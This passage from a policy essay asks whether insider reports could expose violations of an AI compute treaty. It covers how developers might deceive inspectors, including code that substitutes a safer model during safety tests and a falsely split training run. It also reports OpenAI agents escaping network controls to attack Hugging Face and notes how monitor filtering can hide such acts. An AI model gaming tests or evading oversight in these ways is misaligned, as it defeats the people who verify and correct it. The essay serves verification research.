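Sometimes only one number in a developer's report is false. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on a family of AI models, estimates that training the larger one took about 4.6 × 10^23 operations. The estimate relies on measurements of how close to full speed the chips ran at each stage of training a smaller model. If the developer had assumed 30% of full speed throughout, the estimate would have been less than half as large. Nothing suggests that this developer hid anything, and both figures are far below the 10^25 operations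 at which the EU applies stricter rules. But a developer close to a cap could assume the lower speed, and the engineers who monitor the chips might be the only employees who knew the assumption was wrong.

If inspectors also use devices, the developer has to deceive those too, which involves more people. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this. A developer could pad its code with computations that never take place, write code that substitutes a safer model whenever a safety question comes in, or claim to have run a job more often than it did to account for computing it spent on something else. These methods would probably require AI engineers, some skilled in low-level programming, and tampering with the chips themselves would probably require specialists in hardware security. One academic in that field told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps a handful of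 very good groups working on attacks, and that they know each other. The inspectorate might therefore be able to identify most of the leading specialists and offer each a chance to report, though it would miss any whom a security service had trained in secret.

A developer could also declare a violation openly and hope that nobody notices. It might list training data that contains prohibited biological sequences, or release a model without a required approval. Employees would then have no false statement to expose. They could save inspectors time by pointing them to the relevant entry, but the inspectorate would already have the evidence.

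### Undeclared use of a known cluster

Cluster managers assign chips to jobs, deal with failures and keep logs of which account used what. If a developer ran a secret training job on chips it had listed as under repair, the cluster managers would probably see the job in the logs. The researchers on that job would also know about it.

Baker and colleagues also include people who work on a legitimate project that the developer has altered to hide secret work. Suppose an engineer's run took 20 days and the developer declared 35, so that it could use the other 15 for secret work. The engineer would know how long her run took even if she knew nothing about the secret work.

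If the developer rents its chips, the managers work for a cloud provider and may see much less. They know how long the customer used the chips, but not necessarily for what. Confidential Computing, a security feature in some AI chips, is commonly used to hide a customer's work from the provider. Baker and colleagues also want to use it for verification, because it could let inspectors test a model without being able to copy it. It could thus strengthen verification by chips while reducing what cluster staff can report.

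The secret job might also involve using a model instead of training one. Scher and Thiergart point out that it is harder to monitor the capabilities of a model that a developer keeps secret and uses only internally than those of a released model. Inspectors cannot try out such a model, but the employees who work with it every day know that it exists and roughly how good it is, so their reports could be more useful here than reports about a public model.

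### Undeclared clusters

A hidden cluster could be noticed by the widest range of workers, but what they would notice depends on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts around the clock. Such a site could fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but would need cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a contractor who installed an array of them on a small building would probably find the job odd.

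A site with 1,000 chips could use the kind of cooling found on hotels and supermarkets, and one with 100 chips would fit into a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Suppliers and builders would see little unusual about such sites, but a researcher training a model across twenty of them would still know that it is one model.

Staff at a power company would see an AI data center's high, steady load, but smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also produce high, steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts. An employee who reported every steady load of 10 megawatts would mostly be reporting ordinary businesses.

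Reports from employees of the few companies able to build data centers on the seabed would come early. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, the best time to detect such a site is during construction, by watching the manufacturers of suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. Researchers might join only once the chips were running, so their reports would come later but be better informed.

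Office staff would see traces of the project in records. An accountant might process payments for chips that do not appear in her company's inventory, and a lawyer might draw up a lease in the name of a shell company. Wasil and colleagues also mention local residents as possible whistleblowers, who would not be insiders in the sense used here.

### Knowing a fact and knowing that it is a violation

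A technician who unpacks 4,000 AI chips knows that they have arrived but not whether their owner declared them, and her job gives her no reason to ask. She will probably assume, correctly at most companies, that someone at headquarters filed the paperwork.

Past cases give little evidence of how technicians with one puzzling fact would behave, and no good reason to expect them to come forward on their own. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) judged that at least 90% of the whistleblowers in their sample knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. They drew the cases from lists of notable whistleblowers, and all 30 reports succeeded. People who knew only a small part of the wrongdoing may seldom report it, or their reports may seldom become famous.

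Beri and Baker also warn that violations of AI rules may not be clear-cut. For example, an engineer may struggle to judge whether an unreleased system is risky enough for a rule to cover it. Beri and Baker suggest an advice body to help people decide whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

Baker and colleagues propose showing employees their employer's declarations. This would help more directly, because an employee who suspects nothing may still know something that contradicts a declaration. Inspectors could also ask her to describe her work, then compare her description with the declarations.

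An employee who reads the declaration can pick out the detail that matters. A full declaration would include model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), data, code and records of chip use, and inspectors could not ask about every item. The engineer whose run took 20 days would immediately notice the figure of 35. But an employee who wants to protect her employer could adjust her story to match what she reads. Inspectors could reduce that risk by asking for her description before showing her the entries.

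The proposal lets employees read only the entries about their own work in a developer's declarations of computing use, because the declarations contain the developer's most valuable secrets. If every employee could read the full set, any of them could pass it to a competitor. Each employee would therefore check only a small part of the declarations, so inspectors would need employees from many parts of a project.

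Declarations of who owns which clusters are less sensitive. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could use them to choose military targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. States might therefore agree to show a list of declared sites to far more people than could see training code. An electrician would need only this list to check whether a building she wired had been declared. Without it, she could still send the address to the inspectorate, which would have the list, but she might not think the address worth sending.

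### One training run declared as three

Suppose an agreement caps training at 10^25 operations per model, near the middle of the range of strict caps (10^24 to 10^27) that Koopmanschap and Barten found in published proposals. A developer trains a model for 72 days on 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running them at 40% of full speed. The training takes about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, two and a half times the cap.

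The developer declares three separate 24-day training runs, each using about 8.3 × 10^24 operations. It says that each run started from random weights, as the training of a new model normally does, and produced a different model. In fact, the second run continued from the weights the first had produced, and the third continued from the second's, so the developer trained only one model.

Power meters would not expose this. The developer has declared every hour of chip use, so the readings match the declared total. The false part of the declaration is where the second and third runs started. Here is what five employees know:

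| Employee | What she knows | Could she expose the false entry alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Data center technician | The same 10,000 chips ran for 72 days with two short breaks | No. Three separate runs would look the same to her |
| Cluster manager | The second and third jobs each began by loading a very large file that the job before had saved | Probably not. She may not know what the file contains |
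| Training engineer | On days 25 and 49 she restarted training from saved weights | Yes, if she learns that the developer declared random starting weights |
| Tester | The final model performs much better than she would expect after 8.3 × 10^24 operations | No. Better data or training methods might explain it |
| Lawyer who files the declaration | The cap, and the three entries that managers gave her | No. She has never seen how the runs began |

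The engineer may not suspect anything until she sees the declaration, because engineers often stop long runs and resume them from saved weights, for instance after a hardware failure. She could believe that her employer had declared a single run and obtained special permission for it. The lawyer knows what the developer declared but not what it did. If the two of them shared what they knew, either could report the violation, so a careful developer would keep them apart. Showing the engineer the entries for her runs lets her recognize the violation without talking to the lawyer.

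The developer could try to keep the engineer ignorant too, by assigning each run to a different team and telling the second team that its starting file contains random weights. The second team would probably notice the lie within minutes of starting, because an untrained language model predicts the next word of a text almost at random, while one already trained with 8.3 × 10^24 operations predicts it well. Managers would need a more believable lie, perhaps that the team was improving an older model that the developer had already declared.

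The cluster manager's report could still be useful, because the inspectorate can compare it with the declaration. If she mentions that the second job loaded a huge file from the first, inspectors could ask for the weights at the start of the second run and repeat its first steps. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to prove that starting weights are random. Under such a rule, the developer would have to forge the beginnings of two runs, and whoever forged them could report it.

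The engineer also has to know how the agreement counts computing across continued runs. The developer might argue that each continuation creates a new model with its own allowance. *Thomson* shows that the question arises in ordinary practice, since the paper adds up computing stage by stage and gives the figures for preceding models separately. The preceding model there used only about 0.1% as much computing as the larger one, so including it makes no difference. In the split run, the answer determines whether there is a violation. Scher and colleagues propose a separate and much lower cap of 10^23 operations on post-training, which is further training of an existing model. Under such a cap, the second run would be a violation even if the developer admitted that it was a continuation.

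### Violations that insiders see poorly

Few people may know that a developer has falsified a test result. Suppose three people test a model for dangerous capabilities, and their manager leaves the worst result out of the summary that the rest of the company sees. The testers could contradict the summary if they read what their employer declared, but if the manager ran the tests himself, nobody else could. Code that substitutes a safer model during tests is even harder to catch through insider reports, because the testers would record the safe answers in good faith and only the programmers would know. Inspectors would have a better chance of catching either violation if they repeated the tests themselves, on a model they had confirmed was the one in use, than if they waited for a report.

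Insiders may also miss what happens to a stolen model. Suppose a developer trains a model within the rules and declares it truthfully, but another organization copies its weights. The developer's security staff might detect the copying, but they would not see what the thief did next. The thief's employees would see the model in use, though some might not know where it came from. Small-scale use would also take few people, so few could report it. Large-scale use would be easier to catch without insider reports. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that any model in large-scale use has a declared training history, and a thief could not easily supply a convincing one. That check requires inspectors to know which chips are running the model, so a thief with an undeclared cluster could avoid it.

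## How many people must know, and how automation changes the number

The fewer people who could recognize a violation, the less likely it is that one of them will report it. To get a rough idea of how many people a large AI project involves, Baker and colleagues counted the names that three developers listed as contributors in papers about their models:

| Model or model family | Core contributors | All contributors |
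|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The papers date from 2023 and 2024, and the developers defined their categories differently. Core contributors make up 30% of OpenAI's list but 57% of Google DeepMind's, which probably reflects how each company gives credit more than how it organizes its work. The lists also leave out many people who might see a violation, such as data center workers, suppliers' employees and product staff. In its paper, OpenAI thanks Microsoft's cloud division for designing and managing the infrastructure but does not seem to name the division's engineers.

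However, a covert project might not need all the people listed, because a state that only wanted a capable model could skip much of the work of turning it into a commercial product. There seem to be no comparable counts for 2026 models, and no published estimate of the smallest team that could train one.

### The chance of at least one report

The example of 300 people with a 1% chance each follows a general formula. If n people could recognize a violation and each independently reports it with probability p, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance P of at least one report is whatever remains:

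P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person has a 1% chance of reporting, a group as large as GPT-4's 287 contributors would produce at least one report 94% of the time. The 85 core contributors alone would do so 57% of the time, and a group of 30 only 26% of the time.

When p is small, P depends almost entirely on n × p, the expected number of reports. Cutting the group to a tenth of its size therefore lowers P about as much as making each member ten times less likely to report. P reaches 50% when the expected number of reports is about 0.7, which takes 69 people at p = 1%.

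Only people who could recognize the violation count toward n. In the example of one training run declared as three, one employee out of five could have exposed the false entry alone. If the same proportion held for the 287 contributors, n would be 57 and P would fall to 44%.

People also differ in how likely they are to report. One employee with an even chance of reporting adds as much to the chance of a report as 69 colleagues with a 1% chance each. A state that vets its staff therefore gains most by finding the few people likely to report, and can lose most of that gain by missing one.

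### When the whole group is loyal

The formula holds only if each person's decision is independent of everyone else's, which is unlikely when one security service has chosen and threatened them all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the state has chosen only people who would never report. Otherwise, each of the 287 people has a 1% chance of reporting, as before. P is then half of 94%, or 47%.

Adding more people hardly helps. Even with 10,000 people, P could not exceed 50%, because half the time nobody would talk. An inspectorate that knew only the average person's chance of reporting, which is now 0.5%, would put that into the formula and get 76%, far too high.

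Staff may also influence one another. An employee who knows that 200 colleagues have seen the same thing may assume that one of them has already reported it. An accident or the arrest of a popular colleague might instead turn many people against the project at once, making a report more likely.

The difference matters when inspectors have received no reports and must judge how likely a covert project is. Suppose they initially think there is a 20% chance that a state is running one. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate to about 1% if such a project would produce a report 94% of the time, but only to about 12% if it would produce one 47% of the time. Inspectors who wrongly assumed independence would therefore greatly underestimate the chance of a covert project.

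### How long real secrets have lasted

The 1% in these examples is invented, and evidence about the real figure is poor. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated it from three American scandals that insiders exposed. He wanted to show that enormous supposed conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would have collapsed quickly.

In his model, each conspirator has the same small probability p of exposing the secret in any year, deliberately or by accident. With N conspirators, the expected number of leaks per year is φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the probability that the secret comes out within t years is L = 1 − e^(−tφ).

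To estimate p, Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. In one case, staff of the FBI's forensic laboratory knew for six years that some of their methods were unsound. An even chance of exposure over six years corresponds to about 0.69 expected leaks, or 0.116 a year. Dividing that among the 500 people who might have known gives about 0.00023 each, and Grimes's exact formula gives 0.000245. He treated the other two cases in the same way:

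| Case | Most people who could have known | Years until exposure | Estimated p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensic scandal | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Even the highest of these rates is only about 0.025% a year. At that rate, a covert project with 287 people would have a 29% chance of exposure within five years. At the lowest rate, the chance would be 0.6%. Grimes also calculated how many people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure. The answer is about 2,500 people at the lowest rate and about 42 at the highest.

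If these figures are accurate, there is little reason to expect a few hundred employees to expose a covert AI project. There are good reasons to doubt the figures, but some suggest that exposure is more likely than the figures imply, and others that it is less likely.

Grimes deliberately overestimated the number of conspirators to give conspiracy theories the benefit of the doubt. For PRISM he counted the entire staff of the NSA, though he said far fewer people probably knew. If only 300 had known, the same method would give a leak rate per person 100 times higher, and a project with 287 people would have a 43% chance of exposure within five years instead of 0.6%.

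All three secrets came out, however, and the sample can't include secrets that never did. Leaving those out makes people seem more likely to leak than they are. Grimes acknowledges this possible bias but thinks he more than offset it by overestimating how many people knew each secret. That may be true for American agencies, in a country with a free press. It seems less likely for states that can imprison an employee's family. The Soviet Union, for example, hid a biological weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people.

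The 2016 model also has mathematical problems. For conspiracies whose members gradually die off, it shows the chance that the secret has come out by a given year rising and later falling, which is impossible because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. A later paper by Grimes, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, avoids this by adding up the risk over time. Both versions also cap the expected number of leaks at one a year, so a secret would have at least a 37% chance of lasting a year however many people knew it. The cap makes little difference for groups of a few hundred at the rates Grimes estimated.

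His cases also measure how long a secret took to come out, which can be long after somebody first objected. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI scandal in 1998, had written several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. If an outside body had acted on his complaint within a year, the same method would give an estimate of about 0.24% per person per year, almost ten times higher. A formal reporting channel might therefore raise the rate of exposure a good deal, even if people were no more willing to come forward.

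Grimes does not model people's motives, as he points out, but the philosopher Charles Pigden starts from them. As *Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains, Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by defecting. If nobody defects from an alleged conspiracy of this kind for years, that is a reason to doubt it existed. An inspectorate could likewise treat silence as reassuring only where an insider could have reported easily and safely. The test is hard to apply in advance, though. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* argues that Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed PRISM, stood to lose a lot but that the rewards turned out to be greater, and the main evidence for this seems to be that he spoke.

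### How much of the work AI systems now do

Under all of these estimates, the risk of exposure grows with the number of people who know and how long they must keep the secret. AI systems may reduce both the number of people and the length of time.

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, published some of the most specific figures on how much of its AI research and development AI itself carries out in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). Anthropic rated its work on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

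Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work Anthropic measured in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. None of the measured work was at AL5.

Anthropic compiled these figures about itself from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to its systems and staff, monitor such measurements.

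METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic had made roughly as much progress in one year as it would earlier have made in two, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which mainly assisted researchers who remained in control, but it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

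According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that a public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *When AI Builds AI*, a January report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, had already warned that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

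### What a smaller group does to the odds

The share of tasks that Claude leads doesn't show how many fewer people a company needs, because a human supervises each of those tasks, and a company whose employees get more done may give them more work instead of employing fewer. The available measures of productivity also differ. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The company's overall progress, as METR measured it, only doubled.

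Nobody knows how far these gains would let a covert project shrink. The table shows how different reductions would change P, starting from 287 people who could recognize the violation, each with a 1% chance of reporting it. The last column assumes a 50% chance that the whole group is loyal.

| Reduction in staff | People left | P if they decide independently | P with an even chance of a loyal group |
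|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 94% | 47% |
| 26% | 212 | 88% | 44% |
| Half | 144 | 76% | 38% |
| To one-twelfth | 24 | 21% | 11% |
| To one-hundredth | 3 | 3% | 1.5% |

Losing the first quarter of the staff makes little difference, because a group of 287 has more potential witnesses than are needed. P falls steeply only once the group is much smaller than a hundred. Insider reporting could therefore appear reliable through the early years of automation and then weaken quickly.

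A faster project also gives people less time to change their minds. At Grimes's highest leak rate, 287 people would have a 29% chance of exposing a secret within five years. If AI halved both the staff and the duration, that chance would fall to about 8%. METR's finding of doubled progress makes a shorter project plausible, but it concerns a leading company with enormous resources, and a covert project might not speed up as much.

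Automation would also affect some violations more than others. AI systems are taking over the work of the researchers and engineers who could recognize a false declaration, while a hidden site would still need electricians and builders.

Inspectors would need to know how far automation had gone before deciding how much weight to give to an absence of insider reports. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not reflect how much work AI does in practice. One of the measures it proposes is the share of research spending that goes to capital. If a developer's spending shifted from staff to computing, inspectors should expect fewer reports from it, whether or not it was cheating.

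### Violations that nobody has noticed

Even a large staff cannot report something that none of them knows about. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when the models got around the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet. The models broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. OpenAI intended none of this. According to METR's count, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, and about 1,200 exchanged messages and files on an unauthorized board.

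OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it before knowing who was responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

Some OpenAI employees had seen part of what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert from a monitoring tool on June 27. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided they did not need to stop the test. Few people knew the main model involved, since only a small number of OpenAI staff used it for internal research, according to CyberScoop.

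No international agreement applied to these tests, and OpenAI was not running a covert project. But for about a week, nobody at the company could have reported the break-in, because nobody there had recognized it as one. When the number of people who know (n) is zero, the probability of a report (P) is also zero, however willing people are to speak. If AI agents ever started a forbidden training run on their own, the developer's declaration would be false, but its employees might all confirm it in good faith.

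Somebody has to order a deliberate violation, but employees may increasingly depend on automated monitors to learn what AI systems are doing. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Each week, monitoring software flagged about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a human. Such filtering is probably unavoidable with so many agents, but it means that a few people who configure the monitors could keep most of their colleagues from seeing a violation.

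### The people who would remain

Baker and colleagues expect some people to stay involved even if AI systems take over all the engineering. Organizations would still have human leaders, data centers would still need people to build and maintain them, and humans might oversee the AI systems, especially where rules required it.

So far, the evidence from Anthropic supports them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude writes more of the company's code, the need for human review has become the constraint on output. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

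These people may not make good witnesses, because the leaders probably ordered the violation and the builders may not understand what they are building. Suppose a covert project has 10 leaders and overseers with a 1% chance each of reporting it, and 200 builders and suppliers with a 0.1% chance each. The chance that at least one of them reports it, P, is then 26%, about the same as for 30 engineers who all understood the project and had a 1% chance each.

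Overseers are the most promising group, since they would have to know what the AI systems were doing. An agreement could require a minimum number of them for declared projects, but a covert project would ignore the rule. Its sponsors would still have reason to keep some, because agents that nobody watched might attack an outside organization, as OpenAI's did, and the victim's investigation could expose the project. A state willing to take that risk could manage with very few people.

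### AI systems that report violations

AI systems that replace engineers might also replace them as witnesses to violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train all automated AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report any they came across. They recognize that people could undo this training or skip it, but whoever did so would know about the violation and could report it.

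Retraining a model would probably add few human witnesses, since a handful of engineers might be enough. If five people each had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 5%. A state could also start from a model that never had the training, perhaps one its developer had published for anyone to download.

Using many AI systems would not provide many independent witnesses either. Thirty thousand copies of one model share the same training, so if one copy would stay silent in a given situation, the others probably would too. This is an extreme form of the loyal-group problem. The shared training can also work against the violator. If the retraining failed, the project could have thousands of potential informers at once, and its sponsors might find it hard to be sure that the retraining had worked.

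False alarms would be another difficulty. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August. If the agents had wrongly reported one in a million of those decisions to an inspectorate, the inspectorate would have received about 1,000 false reports from one company in one month. Software could sort the reports before a human read them, but the inspectorate would then rely on AI systems to judge which of the agents' reports were credible.

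An AI system also needs a way to get its report out, and developers now have strong reasons to close such routes. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will restrict network access in its tests because of the Hugging Face attack. A misbehaving agent or a spy could try to exploit an exception for messages to an inspectorate. Agents could instead write their reports to a sealed log that inspectors collect on their visits. That might work at declared data centers, where inspectors could also check that the models in use still had the required training, but not at hidden sites, which inspectors wouldn't visit.

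## Insiders who exposed secret state programs

The reporting rates used so far are either invented or based on three American scandals, none of which involved a state hiding weapons from other states. Closer comparisons come from 1986 to 2013, when insiders exposed secret weapons work in Israel, the Soviet Union, Russia and Iraq, and secret surveillance by the United States. Only the Soviet biological program and Iraq's weapons programs clearly broke international obligations. In the other cases, even an accurate report would have given inspectors no violation to confirm.

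### Mordechai Vanunu and Israel's nuclear weapons

Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear center at Dimona from 1976 to 1985. He worked partly in an underground plant that extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. Over two nights in September 1985 he secretly took about 60 photographs, and in January 1986 he left the country with them and his notes. He told his story to the Sunday Times of London, and the resulting article, *Revealed* (Hounam, 1986), reported that the plant had been making warheads for 20 years.

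Experts had long suspected that Israel had nuclear weapons. According to *Israel's nuclear ambiguity*, Vanunu's information was new mainly because it came from an identifiable source. American and British nuclear scientists questioned Vanunu closely, and MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986) reports that he convinced them Israel had built between 100 and 200 weapons.

Vanunu's evidence was more reliable about what he had measured than about what the measurements meant. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021), in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, describe broad agreement that his account was genuine. He recalled that liquid containing 0.175 grams of plutonium per liter flowed through one unit at 20.9 liters an hour. If the unit ran around the clock for 242 days a year, it would have processed about 21 kilograms of plutonium annually.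 He also recalled that the plant made nine 130-gram plutonium "buttons" a week, which comes to about 40 kilograms over the same period, and the newspaper published this higher figure. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin think it is probably wrong, because the plant may have been recasting plutonium from older weapons without Vanunu's knowledge. In that case, even an accurate count of the buttons could have overstated production by a factor of two.

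Inspectors with access to the plant could have settled the question, but Israel has never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not let them in. It still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and the reactor was running in 2021. Israeli agents kidnapped Vanunu before the article appeared. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He spent 11 of them in solitary confinement, according to Jewish Currents' *The Nuclear Whistle-Blower*, and since his release in 2004 the authorities have often rearrested him for breaking restrictions on his speech and movement.

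### Vladimir Pasechnik, Ken Alibek and the Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and production of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it while expanding a weapons program that dated from 1928. Besides five military facilities, nearly 50 institutes and production plants worked on the weapons under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Many of them belonged to Biopreparat, which posed as a pharmaceutical organization. Alibek (1998) told the US Congress in his testimony, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, that the program employed over 60,000 people in total in the late 1980s.

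Western governments had some warning before Pasechnik defected. Anthrax escaped from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and by the mid-1980s American and British agencies had collected much worrying intelligence. But David Kelly (2002), in *The Trilateral Agreement*, an account of the attempt to verify that the program had ended, says it took Pasechnik's defection to produce information credible enough to get Western leaders' attention.

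Pasechnik ran one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes. In October 1989, while visiting France, he asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. British intelligence confirmed his identity within hours, flew him to England and questioned him in a safe house over several years, according to Zilinskas's *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (2006). FAS, an American research organization, says he revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. The public did not learn his name until 1994.

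In May 1990 the United States and Britain protested privately to Moscow. According to University of Maryland slides (2013) that summarize a history of the program, Biopreparat helped write a denial, and its deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov (later Ken Alibek), delivered it to the foreign ministry. The deputy foreign minister told Alibekov he knew that "none of what is written here is true." The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also denied that the weapons existed.

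American and British experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, fifteen months after Pasechnik defected. The two sides had spent months negotiating the length of visits, access and vaccinations. Kelly says this gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one institute, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials contradicted them. At Pasechnik's former workplace, the hosts said some specialized milling machines were for grinding salt.

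Alibek defected in the fall of 1992, after Russian President Boris Yeltsin had admitted the violation and banned the work. His account added detail about a program that was no longer secret. Philip Russell, a retired American general and physician, told the Los Angeles Times (2007) that Alibek had solid firsthand knowledge of anthrax production but was "more fanciful than precise" about some other work.

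In September 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British teams visit any non-military biological site on 24 hours' notice. They visited four in late 1993 and early 1994, according to a written answer in the UK Parliament, and then the visits stopped. Russia never opened its military laboratories. The defectors were only part of the reason the program declined, because the Soviet leadership had begun planning to destroy its stockpiles in 1986, when it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors. Pasechnik lived in Britain until his death in 2001, and Alibek went to work on biological defense in the United States.

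### Vil Mirzayanov and the Novichok nerve agents

Mirzayanov, a chemist, had worked for 27 years at a Moscow institute that developed chemical weapons. Since the 1970s the program had secretly produced a family of nerve agents called Novichok. They were eight to ten times as powerful as anything in the American arsenal, according to an article by David Wise reprinted in the Congressional Record (1994).

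Unlike the two biologists, Mirzayanov spoke out at home, publishing a first warning in a Moscow newspaper in 1991. His wife told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that nobody in the West reacted but his superiors noticed, and when the institute cut its staff the next February he was one of the first to go. A second article, in 1992, named the general he held responsible, and security officers arrested him that October. According to the NZ Herald, he went to jail twice, and the authorities would not tell him the details of the charge because they were also a state secret. In NDTV's *What a Brave Russian Scientist Told Me About Novichok* (2018), the journalist who had reported his claims abroad recalls being summoned by investigators to an old KGB prison for questioning. Prosecutors dropped the case in March 1994 after American protests, and Mirzayanov moved to the United States two years later.

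The Russian government made Mirzayanov's story much easier to believe by charging him with revealing secrets. It did not admit any wrongdoing, though, and that may have been justified. The Independent noted that the research contradicted pledges by Gorbachev and Yeltsin but violated no international agreement, since the treaty banning chemical weapons did not yet exist. After Novichok poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, the Russian Foreign Ministry said several times that Novichok did not exist, according to Proekt, a Russian investigative outlet. States did not add these agents to the chemical weapons treaty's list of controlled substances until 2019, 27 years after Mirzayanov's second article.

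### Hussein Kamel and Iraq's hidden weapons programs

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, kept economic sanctions in place and sent inspectors. Iraq hid its biological weapons program from them for four years. In July 1995, under pressure from the inspectors, it admitted producing biological agents for military use but denied putting them into weapons. The next month Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programs and was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan after a power struggle within the ruling family.

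Iraq's government responded before Kamel had told the inspectors anything. It invited Rolf Ekéus, the head of the UN inspection commission, to Baghdad and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Officials then directed him to a large store of documents on Kamel's farm and blamed Kamel for hiding them. Ekéus interviewed Kamel in Jordan two days later.

Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons on his orders. Western officials paid much less attention to this claim. In a 2002 speech arguing that Iraq was still a threat, US Vice President Dick Cheney cited the defection as an example of what inspections had missed, but did not mention Kamel's claim that the weapons had been destroyed. American search teams found no stockpiles after the invasion of 2003. Kamel's claim was far more accurate than that of "Curveball", the Iraqi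 source who invented a story about mobile germ laboratories. Kamel had returned to Iraq in February 1996 on a promise of pardon, and members of his own clan killed him within days.

### Edward Snowden and American surveillance

As an NSA contractor, Snowden used his access to the agency's computer systems to copy many classified documents. They showed, among other things, that the agency had been collecting records of most Americans' phone calls since 2001. Newspapers had reported parts of this in 2005 and 2006, and some NSA employees had complained earlier, but the government had confirmed very little.

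In 2013 Snowden flew to Hong Kong and gave the documents to journalists. They published a secret court order that required a phone company to hand over its records, and the government acknowledged the program within days. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled the collection unlawful and Congress ended it, though PRISM continued. Prosecutors charged Snowden with theft and violating the Espionage Act. He went to Moscow, and Russia gave him asylum and, in 2022, citizenship.

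### Who spoke from where, and who could act

| Insider | Where he first spoke to outsiders | Time until the government admitted the program |
|---|---|---|
| Vanunu | Abroad, after leaving his job | Never |
| Pasechnik | Abroad, on a work trip | About two and a half years |
| Alibek | Abroad | Already admitted |
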